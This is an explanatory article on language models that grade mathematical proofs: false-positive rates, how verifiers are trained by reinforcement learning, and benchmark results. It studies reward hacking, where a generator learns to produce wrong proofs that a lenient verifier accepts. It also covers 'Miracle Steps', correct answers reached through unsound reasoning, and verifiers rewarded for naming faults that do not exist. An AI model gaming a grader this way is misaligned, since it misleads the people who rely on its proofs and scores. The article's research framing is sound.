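# Language models as graders of mathematical proofs: false positives and their effect on reinforcement learning

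## What is a proof verifier, and what is a false positive?

A generative verifier is a language model that grades mathematics. It reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes an analysis in prose, and then gives a verdict or a score. Developers use such models to pick the best of several candidate proofs, to run benchmarks, and to train other models. In training, the verifier's score is the reward that a second model, the generator, learns to increase. A false positive is a wrong proof that the verifier accepts. False positives inflate benchmark scores, and in training they also lead the generator to write more proofs like them.

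### Matching an answer and reading a proof

Much of the progress of language models in mathematics came from problems that end in a number or a formula, which a short program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, either as a string of characters or with a light test of equivalence that counts 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, credit a large part of the progress to the simplicity of this check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a simple rule for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a response earns 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

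A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference. The problem already states the conclusion, two correct proofs may have almost no lines in common, and a wrong proof can end with the same sentence as a right one. The grader therefore has to check whether each step follows. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs, excludes true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions because a model can pass them by guessing or by matching the answer alone.

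Final-answer rewards have a second weakness, even on problems that have a final answer. A model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which describes a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They add that models trained on such rewards still often write invalid proofs and often call wrong proofs valid.

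### The "Miracle Steps" study

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often right answers rest on wrong reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems from four standard test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then read the solutions and revised the list. The final list had six types.

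The most common type, with 34 cases, was a neglected precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences; the paper's example is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another 21 were "Miracle Steps", in which the derivation loses direction or breaks down and the correct result then appears without justification.

The annotators found errors in the reasoning of many solutions with correct final answers. They judged 304 of 859 such solutions from two models, which the researchers trained with different rewards, to be unsound (about 35%). For the model trained on final answers alone, they judged 152 of 403 unsound (38%).

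The gap stays large when the model may try many times. On AIME 2024, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the researchers estimated how many problems the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The estimate was 26.7% when the reasoning also had to be correct, 31.2 percentage points lower than when only the final answer counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning. In a comparison with human annotators, it rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they judged sound and accepted 9 of the 304 they judged unsound. Its errors on single solutions were therefore mostly too strict, but even rare wrong acceptances add up over a thousand attempts, so the 26.7% could be too high or too low. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reports that automatic accuracy stayed above manual accuracy however many solutions the models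 sampled.

Miracle Steps may occur when the model has partly memorized an answer from its training data and outputs it after its derivation fails. Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer, with no working, and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. The share was 83% for problems with Miracle Steps and 63% for those with other types of flaw, though the researchers describe this link as only a correlation.

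They then replaced the final-answer reward with a grader that scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 using a rubric, a list written for each problem of what earns or loses points. The AIME figure rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and Miracle Steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that happen not to affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to longer and more detailed solutions. None of these problems mainly tested proof writing, so the percentages do not carry over to proofs. But for proofs too, a reward that does not depend on the reasoning gives full credit to bad reasoning.

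### What a generative verifier receives and returns

The usual verifier of the early 2020s, called a discriminative verifier, was a language model trained to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. It output only a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a solution was correct. Some people instead prompted an ordinary chat model to act as a judge ("LLM-as-a-judge"), which produced a written assessment but usually did worse on reasoning tasks than a trained verifier.

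In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) combined the two and introduced the trained generative verifier. They trained a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. In the fuller version, the model writes a step-by-step check of the solution before answering. Because each check can contain mistakes, they sampled 32 checks and averaged the scores.

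In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. Two of them normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution overlooks the word "each" and charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the $16, marked the step as incorrect and gave a score of 0.0015. Few cases are this clear. For an algebra slip from a harder test set, the two scores were 0.827 and 0.438, so the generative verifier's score was correctly below 0.5, but not by much. On a test set of grade-school problems, using the generative verifier to choose among another model's solutions raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. All these tasks had a checkable final answer, and work on proofs came later.

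A current proof verifier works the same way but has more to read. The one that Shao and colleagues built receives the problem, the proof and a general set of grading rules, and needs no reference solution. It returns a summary of the faults it found, followed by a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. Other verifiers return a yes or no, or points out of seven. When there are more than two possible scores, "accepting" a proof requires a cut-off. Mahdavi and colleagues, for instance, count six points out of seven as correct. The written analysis lets a person see why a proof passed or failed, but a verifier can give the right score while naming faults that do not exist.

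### A wrong proof and two verdicts

Consider the claim that if n is an odd integer, then n³ − n is divisible by 24.

> n³ − n factors as (n − 1)n(n + 1). Since n is odd, both n − 1 and n + 1 are even, so the product is divisible by 4. It is also a product of three consecutive integers, so it is divisible by 6. Since it is divisible by both 4 and 6, it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

A careless verifier might write, "The proof factors the expression correctly, uses the parity of n and the standard fact about three consecutive integers, and combines the two to obtain 24. All steps are justified. Score: 1." Here the verifier only describes what the proof does, without checking whether the last step follows.

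A careful verifier would write something like: "The last step fails. A number divisible by 4 and by 6 need only be divisible by 12, as 12 shows. The claim is true, because one of n − 1 and n + 1 is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8, but the proof does not show this. Score: 0."

The careless verdict is a false positive. Testing the claim on particular numbers would not have exposed the flaw, because the claim is true for every odd n and only the argument is wrong. A lenient grader could argue for a score of 0.5 because one extra line repairs the proof. Kong and colleagues asked their expert annotators to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. The missing factor of 2 is the only hard part of the claim, so omitting it is a fatal error. Some cases are less clear, and how a study separates the two kinds of error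 affects every error rate it reports.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a generator writes 100 proofs, of which 20 are correct, and a verifier sorts them as follows.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong proofs | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of proofs that are correct before any filtering, 20 of 100, or 20%. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong proofs that it accepts, 16 of 80, or 20%. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong proofs that it rejects, 64 of 80, or 80%, and equals one minus the FPR. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, 18 of 34, or 53%.

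So a verifier that catches four wrong proofs in five can still hand over a pile in which nearly half the proofs are wrong. The FPR and precision answer different questions, and only precision depends on the base rate:

precision = (TPR × base rate) / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

If the same verifier grades 100 proofs of which 80 are correct, it accepts 72 correct proofs and 4 wrong ones. Its FPR is still 20%, but its precision rises to 95%. High precision may therefore be due more to the generator producing mostly correct proofs than to the verifier rejecting wrong ones.

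Papers often confuse these terms or define them differently. Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 reached the right answer on 29 of them, 4 times by unsound reasoning, and the paper lists 4/29 as its "FP Rate". That is one minus the precision of the final-answer check. An FPR would divide the 4 by the number of all unsound solutions, including those that ended in a wrong answer. In parts of *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the "positive" class is a proof that contains an error, so recall corresponds to the TNR and a false positive is a correct proof that the method flags. Kong and colleagues report TPR and TNR as the table defines them. Mahdavi and colleagues report precision and recall, and a reader would also need the base rate to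 calculate the FPR from these.

These rates do not show which wrong proofs a verifier accepts. Two verifiers can both have an FPR of 20% even if one makes random errors and the other makes systematic ones. A second reading may well catch a random error, but a verifier with systematic errors repeatedly accepts the same kind of wrong proof, for example any proof that cites a plausible but non-existent lemma.

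### Learning from the verifier's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number as its reward. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model is given no correct proofs to copy, so everything it learns about proofs at this stage comes from the reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the most important method for proof training. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and Shao and colleagues later used it to train both their verifier and their generator. For each problem, the generator writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward model scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*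 (2025) explains as a measure of how much better something is than the average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An older method, PPO, needed a second network, comparable in size to the generator, to estimate the expected score. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average score instead.

Suppose the generator writes eight proofs of one theorem, and the verifier gives two of them a 1 and six a 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one of the accepted proofs is wrong, it gets the same +1.7 as the correct one. Because the verifier scores only the finished proof, GRPO gives every word in it the same advantage, so a faulty step gets the same advantage as the correct steps around it. If all eight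 proofs receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO includes a penalty that grows as the generator drifts from a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* describes penalties of this type as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model. The penalty limits how far the generator moves, but it does not depend on whether the proofs are correct.

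Reward hacking is a rise in the measured reward without a matching rise in what the reward was meant to measure. A proof generator's reward is the verifier's score, which is meant to measure whether the proofs are correct, so the sign of reward hacking is a score that rises while expert graders see no comparable improvement. The generator need not plan this, because GRPO makes a certain kind of wrong proof more common if it scores above the group's average.

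## How are language models trained to grade proofs?

Developers usually train a verifier by reinforcement learning too. The verifier reads a labeled proof, writes an analysis and a score, and earns a reward when the score agrees with the label. How readily it later accepts wrong proofs depends on who labeled the training proofs and exactly what earns the reward.

### Expert scores in DeepSeekMath-V2

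Shao and colleagues first collected 17,503 problems from the contest archive of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They prioritized olympiads, national team selection tests, and post-2010 problems that explicitly ask for a proof.

A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, one of the company's reasoning models, then wrote candidate proofs. It was not optimised for theorem proving and tended to write short, error-prone proofs, so the researchers prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the resulting proofs, from areas such as algebra and number theory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the experts scored or how the scores were distributed.

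The grading rules are unusually strict about citations. A solution that cites a result from a paper can score 1 only if it also proves that result. If graders apply this rule consistently, a proof cannot pass by citing a plausible lemma that does not exist.

Training began from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp that the company had already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and code. The reward for each response was the product of two factors. The format factor is 1 if the response contains certain set phrases and a score in the expected place, and 0 otherwise. The score factor compares the verifier's score s′ with the expert's score s:

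R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

An exact match earns 1, a miss by half a point earns 0.5, and a miss by a full point earns 0. The formula uses the absolute difference, so the direction of the miss does not matter. A verifier earns 0 whether it gives 1 to a worthless proof or 0 to a perfect one, so the reward does not specifically favour a low FPR.

Suppose that a proof is either perfect or worthless, and that the verifier assigns probability p to its being perfect. A score of 1 then earns an expected reward of p, a score of 0 earns 1 − p, and a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. The verifier maximizes its expected reward by accepting whenever p is above one half, so it should accept a proof with a 55% chance of being correct. If a false acceptance were instead penalized λ times as heavily as a false rejection, the verifier should accept only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for λ = 3.

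*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested an unequal penalty of this kind in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model keeps training on the test questions. The verifier's false positive ratio stayed high with equal penalties and fell to about 0.6, which is still high, with a heavier penalty on false positives. This is evidence about verifier rewards in general rather than about proofs.

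### Right scores for invented faults

Shao and colleagues noticed a different weakness in their reward. The verifier could receive full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the faults it named did not exist. Like final-answer rewards, this reward depended only on the result. A verifier trained this way may have learned, for example, that untidy proofs are usually bad, without learning to find the errors in them.

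Their remedy was meta-verification, a second check of whether the named faults exist and justify the score. They first trained a verifier on the score reward alone. Experts then graded its analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It gives 0 if every fault in the analysis is spurious and 0.5 if only some are. If all are genuine, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is badly expressed or its score does not match the faults it lists.

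The verifier's new reward was the product of three factors:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The researchers trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert grades so that one model could grade proofs as well as analyses of proofs.

Suppose an expert has given 0 to the earlier flawed proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for odd n, in which only the last step fails. Suppose also that every analysis has the right format.

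| Analysis | Verifier's score | R_score | R_meta | Reward without R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real fault | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls the factorisation wrong, which it is not | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the real fault and the invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the third factor, the first three analyses earn the same reward, so training does not favor the one that shows an understanding of the proof.

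The last row has an R_meta of 1 because the meta-verifier's instructions explicitly require it to treat an analysis that finds no faults as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore penalises the verifier for reporting faults that don't exist, but only the score factor penalises it for missing real ones.

This may even make acceptance more attractive. Take again a proof that is perfect with probability p and otherwise worthless. Suppose that, when the verifier correctly rejects a worthless proof, the faults it names earn an average R_meta of q. Accepting still earns p on average, but rejecting now earns only (1 − p)q. If q is 0.5, accepting earns more when p exceeds one third, compared with one half under the score reward alone. A verifier that suspects an error but cannot locate it therefore has more reason to accept. This follows from the formulas,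 but Shao and colleagues report no measurement that would confirm or refute it.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses reportedly rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these quality grades, which had also been part of the training reward. The rise therefore shows that the verifier learned to satisfy the meta-verifier, which is weaker evidence of better analyses than a fresh grading by experts would have been. Analyses that find no fault also tend to get high grades, so the average would rise if the verifier became more lenient. The unchanged accuracy makes a large shift toward leniency unlikely, but false acceptances could still have risen if false rejections fell.

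The paper reports no false positive rate, either for the trained verifier or for the models trained on final answers that it criticises. Experts gave the system's best proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. But those proofs came from a search with up to 64 verification passes each, so the score is better evidence of the whole system's precision than of how often a single pass accepts a wrong proof.

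### Labels from other models: Proof-RM

Expert grading is slow and expensive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-RM*, therefore had other language models supply most of the labels.

The researchers had considered an easier method, turning proof problems into questions with a checkable answer. One of them, who had some olympiad experience but was not a top-level expert, tried to answer such questions without proving anything. With a minute for each of 50 inequality problems, he got 84% right, mostly by tricks such as setting all the variables equal. With five minutes for each of 20 theorems, he looked for counterexamples and correctly judged whether the theorem was true or false in 70% of cases. A model trained on such questions could learn to guess in the same way, so the researchers decided to train a verifier that reads whole proofs.

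The problems came from OlympiadBench (a collection of competition problems), the Putnam, the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the exercises of students in an olympiad class. Four language models produced new proofs by several methods, and the errors tended to vary by method. Models writing a proof from scratch often mishandled a case analysis or cited a theorem that does not exist. Proofs made by rephrasing a known solution were mostly correct. The most useful wrong proofs came from having a model fill in key steps that had been removed from a known solution. These proofs read like official solutions but had small gaps that were hard to notice.

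Three models then judged each proof, one of them three times, giving five verdicts. The researchers kept a proof only if all five agreed. This removes many random errors but leaves systematic ones. If all three models overlook the same kind of gap, a proof with that gap enters the training set as correct.

To catch such cases, human checkers compared samples of the labels with their own judgement. The researchers grouped the proofs by problem source, generating model and method, and dropped any group whose agreement fell below a threshold, which rose from 75% in the first batch to 90% in the last. Of the 30 groups in their audit table, 18 passed, with agreement between 91% and 100%. The work took under 100 hours, while checking every proof by hand would have taken an estimated at least 1,200 hours.

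Overall agreement can be high even when the labels on wrong proofs are bad, if a group contains few wrong proofs. One group that passed consisted of GPT-5-mini's rephrasings of OlympiadBench solutions. People and models agreed on 21 proofs labelled correct and disagreed on the only one labelled incorrect, so overall agreement was 95%. This group was not typical, since agreement on proofs labelled incorrect was about 93% across all the groups that passed.

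The final training set had 20,904 examples. Based on the published counts, about 67% were correct proofs, so a verifier that accepted everything would have been right on that share of the set. Of the 7,003 negative examples, 1,489 were artificial and easy, such as refusals and very short answers.

### A reward for fluent analyses

Yang and colleagues trained three open reasoning models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to give a verdict of true or false. The basic reward was 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 if it did not, so false acceptances and false rejections earned the same reward, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. They used the training algorithm GSPO, a relative of GRPO that was more stable in their runs.

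In long runs, however, the models collapsed: accuracy dropped suddenly and the output became repetitive and incoherent. Shortly before each collapse, the verifier had begun to write strange analyses that still ended with the right verdict. One analysis keeps returning to whether the instructions require "True" or "True or False", repeats several times that it will look for errors, and finally rejects the proof, which is the correct verdict. Because the verdict was right, the reward also reinforced the rambling.

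The researchers added a judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a role they call "LLM-as-a-RM-for-RM", where RM stands for reward model. It checked each analysis for repeated words, logical loops, hasty conclusions and irrelevant insertions. If it found any, the reward became 0 even when the verdict was right. The researchers did not show the judge the problem or the proof, so that the mathematics would not distract it. In one stretch of training, it flagged between 0.6% and 2% of the analyses. The researchers inspected about 50 flagged analyses and 50 others, and found that the judge was right about roughly 96% of each group.

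They also changed how much each token (a word or piece of a word) counts in training. GRPO averages over the tokens within each response, so that every response has the same total weight. DAPO, a later variant, averages over all the tokens in the group, so that long responses weigh more. With weights of the first kind, the verifier's analyses shrank to hasty assertions late in training. With the second kind, they grew longer and became indecisive. The researchers used a mixture. For a group of N responses, each token in a response of length L_i gets the weight

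η/(N × L_i) + (1 − η)/(L_1 + … + L_N)

with η = 0.6. Take two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. GRPO's weights split the influence 50% to 50%, DAPO's split it 25% to 75%, and the mixture gives 40% to 60%.

The choice may affect the FPR, because a verifier tends to write more about a wrong proof than about a correct one. Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO's weights make the model learn more from short analyses, which are mostly acceptances, and so push it towards accepting proofs. DAPO's weights would push it towards rejecting them. They compared the three settings on reward and length but not on error rates, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

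### What the training achieved

Training raised accuracy for every model size on three sets of human-labeled proofs. The first came from the researchers' own pipeline but used different problems. The other two, the Open Proof Corpus and ProofBench, came from other groups.

| Model size | Own test set | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% to 76.8% | 70.8% to 75.7% | 59.3% to 67.5% |
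| 14 billion | 71.9% to 79.0% | 69.4% to 77.4% | 59.8% to 68.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.5% to 82.4% | 70.2% to 81.3% | 56.9% to 69.4% |

Even the smallest trained verifier did slightly better on their own test set than GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), two of the models that supplied its labels. The test set contains 141 correct proofs and 97 wrong ones, so a grader that accepted every proof would score 59%.

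Yang and colleagues do not state an FPR either, but their figures allow an estimate. They sorted 97 wrong proofs into three types and reported how often the verifier rejected each type. The largest group, at 57%, had gaps in the logic. The trained verifier rejected 56.8% of these, and the untrained model rejected 42.7%. Weighting all three types by their shares gives an FPR of about 43% after training and 56% before.

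The number of proofs matches the number of negatives in the test set, and the rates fit the smallest model. If this reading is right, the verifier accepted about 90% of the correct proofs before and after training, and essentially all of its gain came from rejecting more wrong ones. Training lowered the false positive rate, the error rate that matters here, but the verifier still accepted more than 40% of the wrong proofs.

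The gain depended partly on how the proofs were written. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the test proofs in other styles while keeping their logical structure. The smallest model's advantage over its untrained version shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 3.3 for textbook style, 2.5 for research articles and 1.5 for mathematics forum posts, where its accuracy was 58.2%. A verifier that judged only the logic should have lost little of its advantage, though some of the loss could come from errors that the rewriting introduced or repaired.

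When the researchers trained the smallest model on only the rephrased solutions, it fell from 71.6% before training to 69.9%. They attribute the drop to the loss of diversity in the training proofs. But about 89% of the rephrased proofs are correct, so a verifier trained on them alone sees few errors, which could also explain the drop. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### Checking the mathematics or the prose

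DeepSeekMath-V2 first used labels from experts who scored individual proofs, then automated the labelling in later training rounds. Proof-RM's labels came mostly from unanimous votes among models. This made it practical to build a large and varied set of labelled proofs, but the verifier can learn the models' shared blind spots. Both systems use a second model to give the verifier less credit for some correct verdicts. In DeepSeekMath-V2, that model checks whether the faults the verifier names are real, while in Proof-RM it only checks whether the verifier's analysis reads sensibly.

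An example from Yang and colleagues shows the difference. In the Y2K Game, two players take turns writing S or O in a row of 2,000 squares, and the first to complete SOS wins. The task is to prove that the second player has a winning strategy. In the flawed proof, a "trap" is two S's with two empty squares between them, where whoever plays inside first will lose. The proof's next claim is that the second player can always create a trap because the board has 2,000 squares, which does not follow.

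The untrained model accepted this proof. The trained verifier rejected it and mentioned the real gap, that the second player may not always be able to place the second S. But it also wrongly listed a missing definition of "trap" as a fault, although the proof defines the term. Proof-RM's reward gives such an analysis full marks as long as it reads fluently, because the verdict is right. Under DeepSeekMath-V2's rules, the same analysis would earn half marks because it mixes real and invented faults.

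Kong and colleagues trained a verifier with GRPO and gave it extra reward for finding the same error as an expert, which neither of the previous systems does. Their meta-verifier rewards each analysis for agreeing with the experts' ground truth, so an analysis that misses the fatal step should earn less even if its other criticisms are fair. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to ground its feedback on individual steps.

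## How often do verifiers accept wrong proofs?

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 26.7% of the wrong proofs in AdvancedMathBench, a benchmark that Kong and colleagues published in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted 51.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1%. All three are general-purpose models that were prompted to check proofs, not trained specifically as verifiers. Studies of other proofs have also found high rates, but the rates depend on the choice of proofs, the wording of the prompt and the accuracy of the human labels.

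### Proofs chosen because they are hard to judge

Kong and colleagues took problems from undergraduate and doctoral examinations, textbooks and a Chinese contest for university students. Several leading models wrote proofs, and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small open model, judged each proof several times. The researchers removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones that received mixed verdicts.

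Experts with PhD-level training discarded malformed proofs and labelled the remaining 888 as valid or invalid. They read each proof to the end rather than stopping at the first error, because the first error is often harmless even when a later one invalidates the proof.

Eleven models then judged every proof four times. The table shows their average results. Its last column combines the wrong proofs that a model accepted with those it rejected for a wrong or incomplete reason.

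| Model | TPR | FPR | Wrong proofs accepted, or rejected for a bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 78.4% | 26.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 44.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 60.9% |
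| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 65.0% |

gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2 have the same TPR and the same FPR, which may be a copying error in the paper. Under the stricter test that also checks reasons, gpt-oss-120b's TPR rises slightly to 95.3%, though a stricter test should not raise the TPR.

Claude Opus 4.8 has both the highest FPR and the highest TPR, so the models differ partly in how readily they accept any proof, correct or not. Subtracting the FPR from the TPR roughly measures how well a model distinguishes correct proofs from wrong ones, since a verifier that accepts at random scores zero. GPT-5.5 scores 52 points at its highest setting, Gemini 43 and Claude 34. GPT-5.2 scores 32, which is below Gemini even though it accepts far fewer wrong proofs.

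These rates do not apply to every set of proofs. Removing the easy cases probably raised them, and probably raised Intern-S2's most, because its uncertainty determined which proofs were kept. The rates also vary between samples from the same benchmark. On 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues held out to test their trained verifier, GPT-5.5's FPR was 20.0% and its TPR only 63.2%.

### Which errors escape

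Kong and colleagues checked the reasons behind each verdict by having gpt-oss-120b compare the verifier's analysis with the experts' notes. The assessments from gpt-oss-120b agreed with those of human experts in 96.7% of cases. The average share of wrong proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the verifier had identified the real problem.

GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs, but only 55.1% if rejections with poor reasons are excluded, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had poor reasons. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%. Claude rejected fewer wrong proofs than GPT-5.5, but when it did reject one, it had usually found the real error.

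If a verifier rejects a wrong proof for a bad reason during training, the proof still receives a low reward, so the plain false positive rate matters most directly for the generator. But a verifier that rejects a proof because of harmless notation may accept the same fatal error once the notation is tidied.

Kong and colleagues also sorted the errors in the proofs that verifiers wrongly accepted. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained reasoning errors, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments or false claims, and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. Another 11 had the wrong goal or were based on a misreading of the problem. Intern-S2 accepted 251 wrong proofs, with a similar mix of errors. Reasoning errors may be the most common type in the set, so these counts do not show that they are the hardest to detect.

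GPT-5.5 often missed structural errors in other models' proofs, although such errors accounted for only 2 of its own 94 failed attempts on the benchmark's proof-writing problems. The comparison is imperfect because Kong and colleagues used an automatic verifier to identify the failed attempts, so the count excludes any structural errors the verifier overlooked.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and unimportant choices of notation as errors.

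A separate comparison used 91 proofs of 31 doctoral-level problems to test whether models that write better proofs also judge proofs better. Better provers tended to reject more wrong proofs for the right reason, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, but with only eleven models, that correlation of −0.49 could be due to chance.

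GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was the best prover, but it accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in this subset. Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best prover and accepted 96% of the valid proofs, but it rejected only 47% of the wrong ones. So a model's ability to prove theorems is only a rough guide to how it will behave as a verifier.

### Grading without a filter for difficulty

False positives are also common among proofs that researchers did not select for being hard to judge. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems from ten fields of university mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

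The experts gave each proof one of six possible scores from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which meant it was logically complete with only minor gaps in the exposition. By this standard, 67.7% of the proofs passed. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The paper calls this percentage the "leniency rate", which is the FPR with a cut-off of 0.9.

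A model's overall pass rate can hide these errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, the closest of any model to the experts' 67.7%, but for every 1,000 proofs it wrongly accepted about 128 and wrongly rejected about 83. The two kinds of error largely cancel in the total, so a benchmark that used DeepSeek-V3 to estimate a generator's average success rate would look fairly accurate. The errors do not cancel when a generator is being trained, because it receives a score for each proof.

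The cut-off makes some false positives look worse than they are. The experts gave many proofs 0.75, a score for work that is mostly sound but has a few subtle, fatal gaps. If a model gives such a proof 0.9, that counts as a false positive, just as full marks for a worthless proof would. The models remained lenient when the researchers asked for a pass or fail instead of a score, so the scoring scale did not cause the leniency. But pass-or-fail verdicts do not show how many of the wrong proofs the models accepted were nearly correct.

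Closely related models had similar FPRs on the two benchmarks, 35.0% for GPT-5.2 on AdvancedMathBench and 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro here. But the published pass rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted about 91% of the correct proofs, while GPT-5.2 accepted only 67% on AdvancedMathBench. The comparison is rough because the models, proofs and definitions of acceptance all differ, but it suggests that high FPRs do not come only from selecting difficult cases.

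Some errors were systematic. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 points higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 points too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models penalize complex analysis proofs for not spelling out routine steps that experts accept, and that in combinatorics models reward arguments that merely look rigorous.

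Formatting also had a small effect on some graders. Scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick correlated with how densely a proof used LaTeX, but only at about 0.17 and 0.16, so formatting explains around 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such correlation and still had an FPR of 38.0%, so sensitivity to LaTeX cannot be the main cause of false positives.

### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

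A verifier that grades out of seven can also give a proof too many points without fully accepting it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, studied this with the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They took reference solutions and marking schemes from MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent competitions, and planted errors in the solutions by hand, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. The resulting 48 solutions contained 71 planted errors, including 27 logical gaps and 18 misapplied theorems.

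Two experts checked the marks. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. They scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

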